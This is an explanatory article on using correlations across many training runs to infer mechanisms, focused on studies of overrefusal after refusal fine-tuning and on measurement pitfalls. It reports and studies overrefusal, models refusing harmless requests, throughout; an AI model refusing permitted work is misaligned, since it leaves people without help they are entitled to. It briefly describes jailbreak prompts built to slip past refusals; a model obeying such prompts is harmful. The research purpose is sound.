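# Inferring Mechanism from Correlations Across Many Fine-Tuning Runs

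## What the method is and the terms it needs

Correlating across training runs is a method for explaining how neural networks behave. A researcher trains many copies of a model, sometimes hundreds. For each copy, the researcher measures some feature of its internal organisation and how strongly it shows some behaviour. If the two measurements are correlated across copies, a candidate explanation is that the feature produces the behaviour.

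The behaviour being studied is often a side effect of fine-tuning, an unintended change caused by the training. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, for example, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small models to refuse one of two tasks. They found less overrefusal (refusal of things the model should still do) in models whose parts had specialised by task.

### Runs, seeds and settings

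A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps until the model predicts the next item of a sequence well. Fine-tuning continues from those weights, usually for far fewer steps, on examples the researcher picks to add or remove a particular behaviour.

A run is one model taken through this procedure, and it supplies one data point. A setting is one combination of training data schedule and hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are choices a researcher makes in advance, such as the number of layers or the size of each training step. Researchers call the schedule a curriculum when it sets how much of each task appears at each stage of pretraining.

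Researchers usually train each setting several times with different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the training data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) identifies the same two sources of randomness in fine-tuning, and adds that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning a large model is expensive.

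In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with all other randomness removed, after changing as little as one weight in one copy early in training. The copies reliably reached different solutions. This sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on, and pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable than newly initialized ones, so most of the variety among runs presumably arises in pretraining.

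Much larger models fit that expectation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took billion-parameter models that others had pretrained on 25 data mixtures, with three seeds each. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, then measured how often each copy failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. Across prompts, the failure rates of two copies of the same pretrained model had an average correlation of 0.984. The average was 0.811 for models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, and only slightly lower, 0.779, when the data also differed.

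A random seed does not fully determine the trained model. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, and the three resulting models agreed at only 0.844 on average. Arithmetic on graphics processors is not exactly repeatable, and training amplifies the differences.

This spread makes it harder to compare two recipes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats it as a noise floor, the range of results a researcher gets by changing only the seed, and estimates it at roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. The spread also provides variation that can be used to look for correlations. A within-setting correlation uses runs that differ only in seed, while a pooled correlation combines all runs regardless of setting. The two can differ greatly because differences between settings may produce the pooled correlation.

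### Looking inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention blocks move information from one position in the sequence to another, while feed-forward blocks process each position on its own. Each block reads from a running list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, since it is just the sum of the original input and the outputs of all earlier blocks. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

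Here, a component is usually one attention block or one feed-forward block. A structural measure is a number computed from a model's weights or activations (the intermediate values it produces while processing an input) to describe how the model is organised. One example is specialisation, the degree to which a component matters for one task and not for another. Three techniques provide most of what the method needs.

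Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what stops working without it. The crude version replaces the component's output with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute the average output over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. This is called mean ablation, and it keeps the component's typical output but removes its information about the particular input.

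Direct logit attribution measures how much each component adds to the score of the right answer. The stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so the score is also a sum, with one term for each component. A rescaling step just before the scores makes this slightly inexact, so Bruijns and colleagues hold the scale fixed at its actual value to make the terms add up. The method changes nothing in the model, so it cannot show what would happen without a component. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) warns that it will tend to overstate the effect of removing one, because other components compensate.

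Activation patching copies an internal activation from one forward pass (one run of the model on an input) into another. Heimersheim and Nanda's example uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves a component's activation on the Louvre prompt, inserts it while the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. If it does, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

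The direction of copying determines what is tested. Suppose a clean input produces the right behaviour and a corrupted one does not. Copying a component from the clean run to the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour, as does ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that neither result implies the other. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not fix it, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone fixes the output, but corrupting A alone does not break it.

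The second arrangement is common in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed, so its importance appeared to be less than a third of its true size. Bruijns and colleagues found an extreme case, in which an attention block could restore one task by itself although the models performed that task almost perfectly without it. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the evidence for a circuit as strong only if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used to find it.

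All of this concerns one finished model and the inputs chosen to test it. Patching can establish that a block carries a task, but showing that the block's organisation is why later fine-tuning also affected another task requires comparing models.

### Correlation, with five invented runs

The numbers below are made up for illustration. Five runs have specialisation scores from 1 to 5, and the last column gives the percentage of harmless requests that each fine-tuned model refuses.

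| Run | Specialisation | Overrefusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 30 |
| C | 3 | 50 |
| D | 4 | 20 |
| E | 5 | 10 |

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 to 1 (a perfect rising line). The calculation starts with each run's difference from the average in both columns. Multiplying each run's two differences and adding up the products gives −110 here. Squaring the differences and adding them up within each column gives 10 and 1720. Dividing −110 by the square root of the product of those two sums gives r = −110 / √(10 × 1720) ≈ −0.84.

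Squaring r gives 0.70, so a straight line fitted to the points accounts for 70% of the variance in overrefusal. "Accounts for" describes how well the line fits and does not imply causation, though readers often assume it does.

Spearman's correlation applies Pearson's formula to the ranks instead of the raw values. It is −0.90 here because only runs B and C are out of order. It suits relationships that consistently decrease but not in a straight line, and a single extreme run affects it less than it affects Pearson's correlation.

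The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if specialisation and overrefusal were unrelated and every pairing of the two columns were equally likely. Five overrefusal figures have 120 possible orders, and 14 of them give a correlation at least as strong as the observed r of −0.84, in either direction, so p = 14/120 ≈ 0.12. A correlation this strong from five runs is therefore quite compatible with chance, while the same r from several hundred independent runs would not be.

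A p-value is also easy to misread. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the American Statistical Association's principles, one of which is that a p-value does not measure the probability that the hypothesis is true, or the probability that chance alone produced the data.

### From the correlation to the mechanism

The argument that researchers build on such numbers has four steps:

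1. Train many runs, letting the settings, the seeds or both vary.
2. In each run, compute a structural measure S and measure the side effect Y.
3. Find that S and Y correlate across the runs.
4. Conclude that S produces Y, and hence that changing S would change Y.

Steps 1 to 3 are observation, and step 4 is an inference that can fail even when the observations are sound. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) carried out the equivalent of steps 1 to 3 on 270 small transformers, with 15 runs for each of 18 hyperparameter combinations, and then tested step 4. They trained the models to judge strings of parentheses using examples that fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing symbols and the other requiring proper nesting. They then used strings with equal numbers but bad nesting to find out which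 rule each model had learned.

Models with an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention block) that tracked nesting errors usually followed the nesting rule. For the test in step 4, Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, which removes any such tracking. Models with one type of tracking head got worse at the nesting rule, as predicted in step 4, but models with the other type got better. The second type was working against the rule, even though it correlated with the rule just as well as the first.

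At least five other readings can explain a correlation between S and Y.

A common cause may drive both S and Y. In the parentheses experiment, no one-layer model had a tracking head or learned the nesting rule. Pooling one-layer models with deeper ones would therefore produce a correlation through depth, even if the heads did nothing. Li and colleagues checked that the association also held among two-layer models alone and among three-layer models alone. Comparing runs that differ only in seed rules out the settings as a common cause, but a seed can still make a model learn everything a little better or worse, which may move S and Y together.

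Causation may run in reverse, from the behaviour to the structure. Li and colleagues suspect something close to this for their second type of head, which may be a spandrel, meaning a by-product of learning the nesting rule. They also conjecture that these heads may instead malfunction on unfamiliar strings. For side effects of fine-tuning, the risk of reverse causation is greatest when a researcher measures S only after fine-tuning, which may itself have rearranged the model. Measuring S beforehand establishes that it came before the behaviour but doesn't rule out a common cause of both.

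The two measures may correlate because they share an ingredient. If S is the accuracy a model loses under ablation and Y is the accuracy it loses in fine-tuning, a model with low starting accuracy can't lose much in either case, so S and Y will correlate across models. Using the same instrument for both measurements can also create a correlation. Chang and colleagues used an automatic judge to label refusals, and worried that models with shared pretraining would give near-identical answers on which the judge would repeat its errors, inflating their agreement. To check, they labelled 1,200 responses by hand. The extra agreement between these models fell from 0.203 with the judge's labels to 0.156 with human labels, so most of it was real.

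Choosing which runs to analyse can create a correlation or hide one. Suppose strong specialisation and low overrefusal each raise a model's final accuracy, and a researcher discards every run below an accuracy threshold. A weakly specialised run then stays in the sample only if its overrefusal is low. Among the remaining runs, weak specialisation will tend to go with low overrefusal, even if the two are unrelated in the full set.

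Correlations can also arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and got statistically significant responses, because they did not correct for the number of places they tested. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, whose activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05. A researcher who tests twenty unrelated structural measures against one side effect should expect about one to pass that threshold by chance.

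### Why researchers use it anyway

A single model has one value of S and one value of Y, so studying it alone cannot show whether the two vary together. Yet in *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe that most circuit analysis examines a single model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an older language model, they typically don't know whether the same circuit exists in the next size up or in a copy trained from another seed. Training a population of models lets them test this directly.

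Small models also make it practical to train a whole population. Pretraining one model for the main experiment of Bruijns and colleagues took about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, so a hundred would take roughly a day and a half on that card. Training time rises steeply with model size. Chang and colleagues cite a project whose seven-billion-parameter models took about 15,000 hours each on a data-centre processor. Studies of this kind therefore tend to use toy models or collections that others have pretrained and released, which leaves open whether their results hold at the scale of commercial systems.

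Li and colleagues defend the correlational approach. They point out that geneticists have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance by correlation, and that experiments editing single genes can mislead by disturbing unrelated processes. Their tracking heads predicted how a model would treat unfamiliar strings, whether or not the heads caused that behaviour. This defence is fair if the aim is to predict which models will misbehave, but a developer who hopes to prevent overrefusal by building models with a different internal structure needs step 4 to be true.

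## The overrefusal study: what was trained and what was found

Bruijns and colleagues tested whether the order in which a model learns two similar tasks affects how cleanly a developer can later suppress one of them. They mainly varied the pretraining curriculum, then trained each model to refuse one task and measured the effect on the other.

### Two copying tasks

Each input holds four worked examples and a query. Each example is a five-symbol string followed by a colon and a label. The label is the string's first symbol in the copy-first task and its last symbol in the copy-last task.

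| Task | Four examples | Query | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-first | kqzbn:k, fhdsi:f, owrxc:o, vutpl:v | jaegm: | j |
| Copy-last | tphwq:q, jvbom:m, keurd:d, scfan:n | yzigl: | l |

The input doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer the rule from the four examples and apply it to a fifth string. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the rule from its input without any change to its weights. A model that ignores the examples can still narrow the answer to the first or last symbol, but it will be right only about half the time.

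The main experiments used two-layer transformers. Bruijns and colleagues trained each model for 120 epochs (passes through the same 20,000 sequences) and tested it on 500 new sequences, half from each task.

### Balanced and imbalanced pretraining

The balanced curriculum drew half its sequences from each task throughout. The imbalanced curriculum started with 90% copy-last and 10% copy-first, held that mixture for 10 epochs, moved steadily to 50:50 over the next 80, and stayed there for the last 30. Both curricula ended on the same mixture, but about two thirds of the imbalanced curriculum's sequences were copy-last overall.

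All 100 seeds trained on the imbalanced curriculum applied the right rule to new sequences, compared with 22 of 100 on the balanced one. (The paper's appendix describes 30 seeds per curriculum, so these counts presumably come from a larger batch.) The balanced models that failed had learned the possible answers but not how to choose between them, and they kept splitting their probability between the first and last symbol throughout training.

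Three variations help narrow down the cause. Starting with copy-first instead of copy-last worked just as well, with 30 of 30 seeds generalising. A constant mixture of 15:85 or 85:15 also worked in all five seeds, though more slowly, so the gradual fade is not essential. Bruijns and colleagues think a lopsided mixture creates an implicit curriculum, in which the model learns the common task before the rare one. When they drew fresh sequences for every epoch, so that memorising the training set could not help, 19 of 20 imbalanced seeds generalised and none of the 20 balanced seeds did. This surprised them because more varied data usually encourages in-context learning.

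### Teaching a model to refuse one task

For fine-tuning, the researchers chose one task to refuse and one to keep. The refused task made up 90% of the sequences, with a special refusal token replacing the right answer. The other 10% came from the kept task, with its answers unchanged. Fine-tuning lasted three epochs, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) thirty times smaller than in pretraining. Overrefusal here means producing the refusal token on the kept task.

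Balanced models learned to refuse the chosen task, but partway through training they also began refusing the task they were meant to keep, and their accuracy on it dropped. Imbalanced models showed little of this, whichever task the researchers chose to suppress. Bruijns and colleagues compared only models that had reached 90% accuracy on both tasks, so they included only the minority of balanced models that had learned the rules.

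The balanced models also largely recovered from the spillover by the end of fine-tuning, probably because the kept-task examples gradually corrected them. Testing only the finished models would therefore have missed most of the difference between the curricula. The study does not show what would happen in a fine-tuning set with no kept-task examples to counteract the refusals.

### Separate routes and shared routes

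To find out why the curricula differed, Bruijns and colleagues examined the pretrained models before any refusal training. They first mean-ablated the second layer's attention block. Imbalanced models then scored 2.06% on copy-first and 99.1% on copy-last, so they needed the block for copy-first but hardly at all for copy-last. Balanced models fell to 51.9% on copy-first and 42.9% on copy-last, close to what a model would get by guessing between the first and last symbols. This suggests that balanced models used the block to tell the two rules apart.

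Activation patching gave a finer picture. The researchers corrupted each input by relabelling its four examples according to the other rule, leaving every string unchanged. Accuracy on the original answer dropped from about 99% to about 3%. They then restored one internal activation at a time from the uncorrupted pass and computed the recovery:

recovery = (patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy)

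A recovery of 0% means the patch did nothing, and 100% means it fully restored the model's performance. Some patches targeted the separate inputs of the attention block. An attention block computes a query, a key and a value at each position. It compares a position's query with the other positions' keys to determine where that position attends, and the values are the information the position collects from there.

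| What the researchers restored in the second layer | Imbalanced: copy-first | Imbalanced: copy-last | Balanced: copy-first | Balanced: copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention keys | 81.2% | 39.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Attention values | 19.7% | 19.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Attention keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input to the feed-forward block | 54.9% | 89.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In balanced models, both tasks relied entirely on the attention keys. In imbalanced models, copy-first depended mainly on the keys, while copy-last could reach the output through the feed-forward block. According to Bruijns and colleagues, the first layer's attention wrote the copy-last answer into the residual stream, where the second feed-forward block read it.

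The separation is partial, since the second attention block can still restore copy-last in imbalanced models, so Bruijns and colleagues limit their claim to each task's primary route. The imbalanced seeds also varied widely. The standard deviations of the four recoveries for keys and feed-forward input range from 21 to 37 percentage points, while those for balanced models are all below one point.

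The researchers also compared the residual stream after the last block on pairs of prompts that differed only in the task. In balanced models, the two activations pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity near one) when refusal training began, and the angle between them grew slowly. In imbalanced models, they were nearly at right angles from the start. Bruijns and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor this angle during fine-tuning as an early warning of side effects.

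They also patched the fine-tuned models and concluded that refusal reuses components the model already had. Direct logit attribution was consistent with this, as most of the refusal token's score came from the last two layers (presumably the second attention and feed-forward blocks, since these models have only two full layers). They use this reuse to explain the spillover. If both tasks reach the output by one route, a weight change that turns copy-last answers into refusals also changes copy-first answers, whereas with two routes, fine-tuning can change one and leave the other mostly intact.

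### A second experiment with rule-breaking sentences

A second experiment separates the order of learning from the amount of each task, which the copying experiment does not. Bruijns and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on artificial sentences describing people, with five rules linking the details, such as that anybody named Alice must be a builder. In the balanced curriculum, 40% of sentences broke the rules throughout. In the imbalanced one, the share rose from 5% to 80%, with the same average. Both ended with fine-tuning on sentences that broke no rules.

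Afterwards, both groups almost never broke a rule when generating sentences freely. But when a prompt set up a rule and asked for the detail it governed, balanced models gave rule-breaking answers more often. Models trained on the reverse schedule, from 80% down to 5%, behaved better than the imbalanced models before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they were as prone to break rules as models trained at a constant 80%. The effects of early training therefore persisted through later pretraining and fine-tuning.

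This supports the claim about order, but it concerns how fully fine-tuning removes an unwanted behaviour, not what else fine-tuning damages. Only the copying tasks provide evidence linking internal structure to overrefusal.

### The sweep and its two correlations

To check that their findings did not depend on one choice of hyperparameters, the researchers repeated the copying experiment, changing one hyperparameter at a time. They varied the learning rate, the batch size (how many sequences go into each training step), the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the network's width and the starting imbalance. They ran each setting with ten seeds, for both two-layer and four-layer networks. One-layer networks could not learn the tasks at all.

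The study computed two numbers for each run. Total specialisation adds up how unequally ablating each block hurts the two tasks. Peak overrefusal is the highest refusal rate on the kept task at any point in fine-tuning. The two correlate at r = −0.70 (p = 1 × 10⁻¹⁵¹) across the two-layer runs and at r = −0.21 (p = 3 × 10⁻⁵) across the four-layer runs. Both p-values are far below the usual thresholds, but a straight line accounts for 49% of the variance in overrefusal at two layers and only about 4% at four.

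Both correlations are pooled over all curricula and hyperparameters, and Bruijns and colleagues draw a modest conclusion from them. They had noticed that some balanced models also specialised under certain hyperparameters, and that these models overrefused less. They present the correlations as confirming this pattern, "a negative correlation for both two and four layers". Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that imbalanced pretraining makes refusal training more selective *because* it separates the tasks into different circuits, and bases it on the ablations and patching. In the discussion they say only that entangled circuits "may modulate" overrefusal.

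The specialised balanced models are the most interesting part of the sweep because they developed both the structure and the selectivity despite having the "wrong" curriculum. The curriculum therefore cannot be the only thing connecting the two. The models' hyperparameters differed, however, and might have affected both.

Bruijns and colleagues say it is not yet clear how far these effects occur in larger models, which have to learn many overlapping tasks, and that the simplicity of the tasks they studied may limit the relevance of their findings. They still advise developers to expect more interference during fine-tuning between tasks that a model learned at the same time. The drop from −0.70 to −0.21 when the depth doubled is a further reason for caution, since commercial models have dozens of layers.

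### How others explain overrefusal in large models

Researchers who study overrefusal in large language models have mostly looked for its cause in the fine-tuning data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes overrefusal to harmless wording in harmful training examples. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains "can you help me" and "create a video", and a model trained to refuse the request may come to associate those phrases with refusal.

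To test this, they had GPT-4o strip the harmful intent from harmful training prompts while keeping everything else. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. A Llama-3-based model refused 4% of these prompts before safety training and 71% after it, with a weight of 0.2 on the refusal examples in the training mix. The rate fell to 45% for versions reworded to be much less like the originals.

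Xue and colleagues then trained the model to answer the cleaned-up prompts. With only 248 of them, the model refused 21% of ordinary chat prompts, compared with 57% when its harmless examples were about 22,000 general instructions. However, the share of harmful prompts that got past its refusals on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8%.

Repetitive answers may also cause overrefusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four models on the same prompts and changed only the responses to harmful ones. When a stock apology came before the explanation, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the XSTest test set. When they deleted the apology and kept the explanation, it answered 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. When they moved the apology to the end of the response instead,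 the model answered 60% of the harmless prompts. This is good evidence that the form of the training responses matters, because the prompts and the starting model were the same throughout.

In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026, first presented at NeurIPS 2025), Liu, Zhou and colleagues connect repetition to internal structure. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on mixtures with increasing shares of safety data. The false refusal rate rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% at a 40% share and 97% when all the data was safety data. Meanwhile, the main directions of variation in the residual stream moved away from those of the model that had seen no safety data. The correlation between the false refusal rate and alignment with that model's directions is about −0.94, calculated from the eleven pairs of values in the paper.

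That correlation is much stronger than either of those in the copying study, but it is weaker evidence of mechanism because the share of safety data varied between models and could have driven both quantities. Liu and colleagues also report an intervention, an extra training penalty that raised the proportion of XSTest prompts answered from 51% to 86%. They blame false refusals on variance concentrating in a few directions and say the penalty discourages this, but training on the formula they print would increase the concentration. The penalty's success is therefore little evidence about whether concentration causes false refusals.

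Earlier research had found that removing a single direction from a model's residual stream activations stops it from refusing harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, examined whether the same direction explains refusals of harmless tasks, such as translating an alarming sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it cut overrefusal from 55% to 25%, but cut correct refusals even more, from 65% to 20%. Steering the model with directions specific to each task eliminated overrefusal and left correct refusals at 30%. They conclude that overrefusal directions depend on the task, while refusals of harmful requests share one direction.

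The samples are small, with 48 overrefusals in the main dataset, all from translation and sentiment analysis. Replacing the output of a single attention head rarely changed the outcome, and the strongest heads reversed only 3 of 49 overrefusals. By contrast, *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces overrefusal to a small set of oversensitive heads and reduces it by weakening them. The two results may be compatible, since Wang and colleagues weakened several heads at once and also adjusted the model's output scores.

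### Do these explanations compete with the circuit account?

Kim and Kim kept the pretrained model fixed and changed the fine-tuning data, while Bruijns and colleagues kept the fine-tuning data fixed and changed the pretraining. Overrefusal changed in both experiments. These findings mostly don't conflict. The fine-tuning data may determine which harmless prompts are at risk, and the model's existing structure may determine how far the training to refuse spreads to them.

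The copying tasks give some evidence that the data explanations are incomplete. The refusal in those experiments was a single token, about as repetitive as a refusal can be, yet imbalanced models overrefused very little. So repetition alone is not enough to cause overrefusal, at least when some of the fine-tuning examples show the model what to keep doing. The two tasks also have the same format and use the same symbols, so every superficial cue that accompanied refusal was also present in the task the model was meant to keep doing. On the trigger account, all the models should have been vulnerable. The imbalanced models refused selectively, which suggests that a model can ignore shared cues if it already represents the relevant distinction separately.

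The closest parallel in a large model comes from Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They studied gradients, the directions in which training examples push a model's weights. Take a harmless prompt x, and let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. Suppose training takes one small step of size η on harmful examples whose combined gradient is ḡ. To a first approximation, m changes by

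Δm ≈ η · ⟨g′ − g, ḡ⟩

Here g′ is the gradient for the harmless prompt x when the training target is a refusal, g is the gradient when the target is the helpful answer, and the angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when two directions agree. If learning to refuse harmful requests pushes the weights more towards refusing x than towards answering it, the model becomes more likely to refuse x. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found that the gradients from harmful requests resembled g′ more than g.

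This is how weight updates would be expected to produce spillover through a shared route. Chen and colleagues also report that harmful and wrongly refused prompts look distinct around layer 13 and overlap increasingly in deeper layers. This evidence is weaker than the gradient measurements because it comes from two-dimensional plots of a space with thousands of dimensions. They did not identify circuits or vary pretraining, so it is unknown whether a different pretraining history would have kept the gradients apart.

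The findings of Maskey and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the idea that separating tasks is enough to protect them. Their model separated its tasks very clearly by the middle layers but still overrefused. This is probably because harmful requests can occur in any task, including translation and sentiment analysis, so the model needs to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. In the copying experiments, the researchers had designed the two tasks, so they knew what to compare. Anyone repeating the analysis on a large model would first have to decide which distinction to measure specialisation for, and a poor choice could make a highly organised model look safe when it isn't.

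There is little evidence so far about the order of pretraining at larger scale. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the start, after 20% or 60% of training. Earlier introduction generally made it easier to tell safe from harmful text using the models' final-layer activations. Under ordinary sampling, it did not increase overrefusal, and compliance with harmless requests improved, but refusals rose slightly with a safety-focused method of generating text.

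As in the copying study, the timing of pretraining data changed both the representations and the later behaviour. But Sam and colleagues varied when safety data arrived, whereas the copying study varied whether the model learned two similar tasks together or one after the other. Starting later presumably also means the model sees less safety data, which makes the effects of timing and amount hard to separate. Sam and colleagues also tested too few schedules to show whether models whose representations better separate harmful content overrefuse less.

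## Measuring the side effect and the internal structure

Each run in the copying study's sweep contributes two numbers to the correlation, a peak overrefusal rate and a total specialisation score. Researchers could reasonably define either number in other ways, some of which would rank the runs differently. Both also contain measurement error, which usually makes the observed correlation weaker than the true one.

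### Peak or final overrefusal

Bruijns and colleagues measured overrefusal on copy-first while training a model to refuse copy-last, and on copy-last while training it to refuse copy-first. For the correlation, they used the higher of the two peaks.

The peak rate reflects the mechanism more directly than the rate at the end of fine-tuning, though it is less relevant to someone who only cares about the finished model, which is the one a developer would release. Even the balanced models had largely recovered by the end, so most runs would have had final rates close to zero, leaving little variation to correlate with anything. Including fewer kept-task examples than the study's 10% could make the final rate more informative.

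Taking the maximum over the two tasks can also change how runs rank. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one run overrefuses 40% of the time in one direction and never in the other, while a second run overrefuses 25% of the time in both. The first run is worse by the maximum (40% against 25%) but better by the average (20% against 25%). The maximum suits a worst-case question, but it hides which task spilled over onto the other, so it makes sense to also report the two directions separately.

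Noise also biases a maximum upward. Suppose a run's true overrefusal rate is 10% at each of ten checkpoints, and each checkpoint's rate is estimated from 250 fresh test sequences. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the measured peak averages about 12.9% even though the true rate never changed. With two directions there are twenty estimates, and the expected peak is about 13.5%. Reusing the same test sequences at every checkpoint makes the errors more alike, which shrinks the bias.

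This bias hardly matters for a run that peaks at 60%. It matters more when most runs overrefuse only a little, because it differs between runs. It is zero for a run that never overrefuses, largest for true rates near 50%, and grows with the number of checkpoints. In a sweep over batch size, smaller batches mean more training steps per epoch, so if a researcher tests every fixed number of steps, the small-batch runs have more checkpoints and therefore more bias. The researcher can correct for this by finding the peak checkpoint with half of the test sequences and measuring the rate there with the other half, or by averaging the rate over all checkpoints.

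### Refusals or lost accuracy

The copying study's appendix charts overrefusal across hyperparameters. The text describes the plotted quantity as the maximum refusal on the kept task, but the caption describes it as the maximum decrease in accuracy on that task. These quantities can differ because accuracy also falls when a model gives the wrong symbol instead of refusing, and refusing a question the model would have got wrong anyway doesn't lower accuracy.

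If the model is equally likely to refuse questions it would have got right and questions it would have got wrong, the lost accuracy is the refusal rate multiplied by the starting accuracy. A refusal rate of 60% then lowers accuracy by 59 points in a model that started at 99%, but by only 30 points in one that started at 50% because it was guessing between the first and last symbols. This is the shared-ingredient problem described earlier, since starting accuracy may also affect the specialisation score.

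The refusal rate is the better main measure for this reason, and Bruijns and colleagues appear to have used it for the correlation. Lost accuracy is still worth reporting because it also reflects other damage, such as the model starting to answer copy-first questions with the last symbol.

### Matching runs on the intended refusal

A run can have low overrefusal simply because it has learned little refusal of any kind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that run F finishes fine-tuning with 95% refusals on the task it should refuse and 30% on the task it should still perform, while run G finishes with 50% and 15%. Run G has lower overrefusal at the end of fine-tuning. But when run F refused 50% of the first task, it refused only 10% of the second, so it was more selective than run G at the same level of intended refusal.

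In large models, refusals of harmful and harmless requests are closely tied. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models with better scores for refusing harmful requests tended to have worse scores for overrefusal. The same pattern appears in *SSP-Bench* (2026), a set of automatically generated safety tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku responded safely to about 99% of its harmful prompts but accepted only 68% of the harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash responded safely to little more than half of the harmful prompts and accepted all the harmless ones. Across 15 of the models in the ranking, the rank correlation between safe responses to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones is about 0.85.

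Those comparisons are between models that differ in many ways, but the link also appears within a single model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. They extracted 11 directions from different kinds of refusal. With each one, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together as they increased the steering strength.

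A simple way to match runs is to record overrefusal at the first checkpoint where refusal of the intended task reaches a fixed level, say 90%. A run that never gets there has no score, so the level should be one that nearly every run reaches. Researchers can avoid picking a level by plotting overrefusal against intended refusal throughout fine-tuning and comparing the curves. The peak score in the copying study does not account for how much intended refusal a model had learned by then.

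Some models already refuse many harmless requests without any safety data in their fine-tuning mix, as in the experiments on repetitive safety data. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, account for this by measuring every score as a change from the unmodified model. Besides the behaviour they want to alter, they track related behaviour that should stay the same, first on ordinary prompts and then on jailbreaks. The copying study didn't need to subtract a baseline because its refusal token was reserved for fine-tuning, so the token's rate should start at about zero. Subtracting a baseline adds its measurement error to the score.

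### Overrefusal tests for large models

Large models have no single kept task, so researchers measure the side effect with collections of harmless prompts that look harmful. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known ones. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts of ten types, plus 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A typical safe prompt uses a word such as "kill" in a question about ending a computer process. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts. A language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them into harmless ones that still sounded harmful, and several models then filtered the results. A hard subset holds 1,000 prompts that several strong models rejected.

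Zhou and colleagues found many unsafe prompts among those that OR-Bench labels safe. These errors bias the overrefusal score, because correctly refusing such prompts raises a model's score, and the models that learned the intended refusal best are the most likely to refuse them. Automatically generated prompts can be mostly free of this problem. When two people independently labelled 200 of the overrefusal prompts in *SSP-Bench*, both marked 198 of them as harmless.

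The measured overrefusal rate also depends on how refusals are detected. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares a safety classifier, LlamaGuard-3, with a simple search for refusal phrases on XSTest. For fine-tuned models, the classifier usually gave lower overrefusal rates because it judges whether a response is safe, and an unnecessary refusal is safe. The same paper cites earlier work in which phrase matching came close to the judgements of three human annotators.

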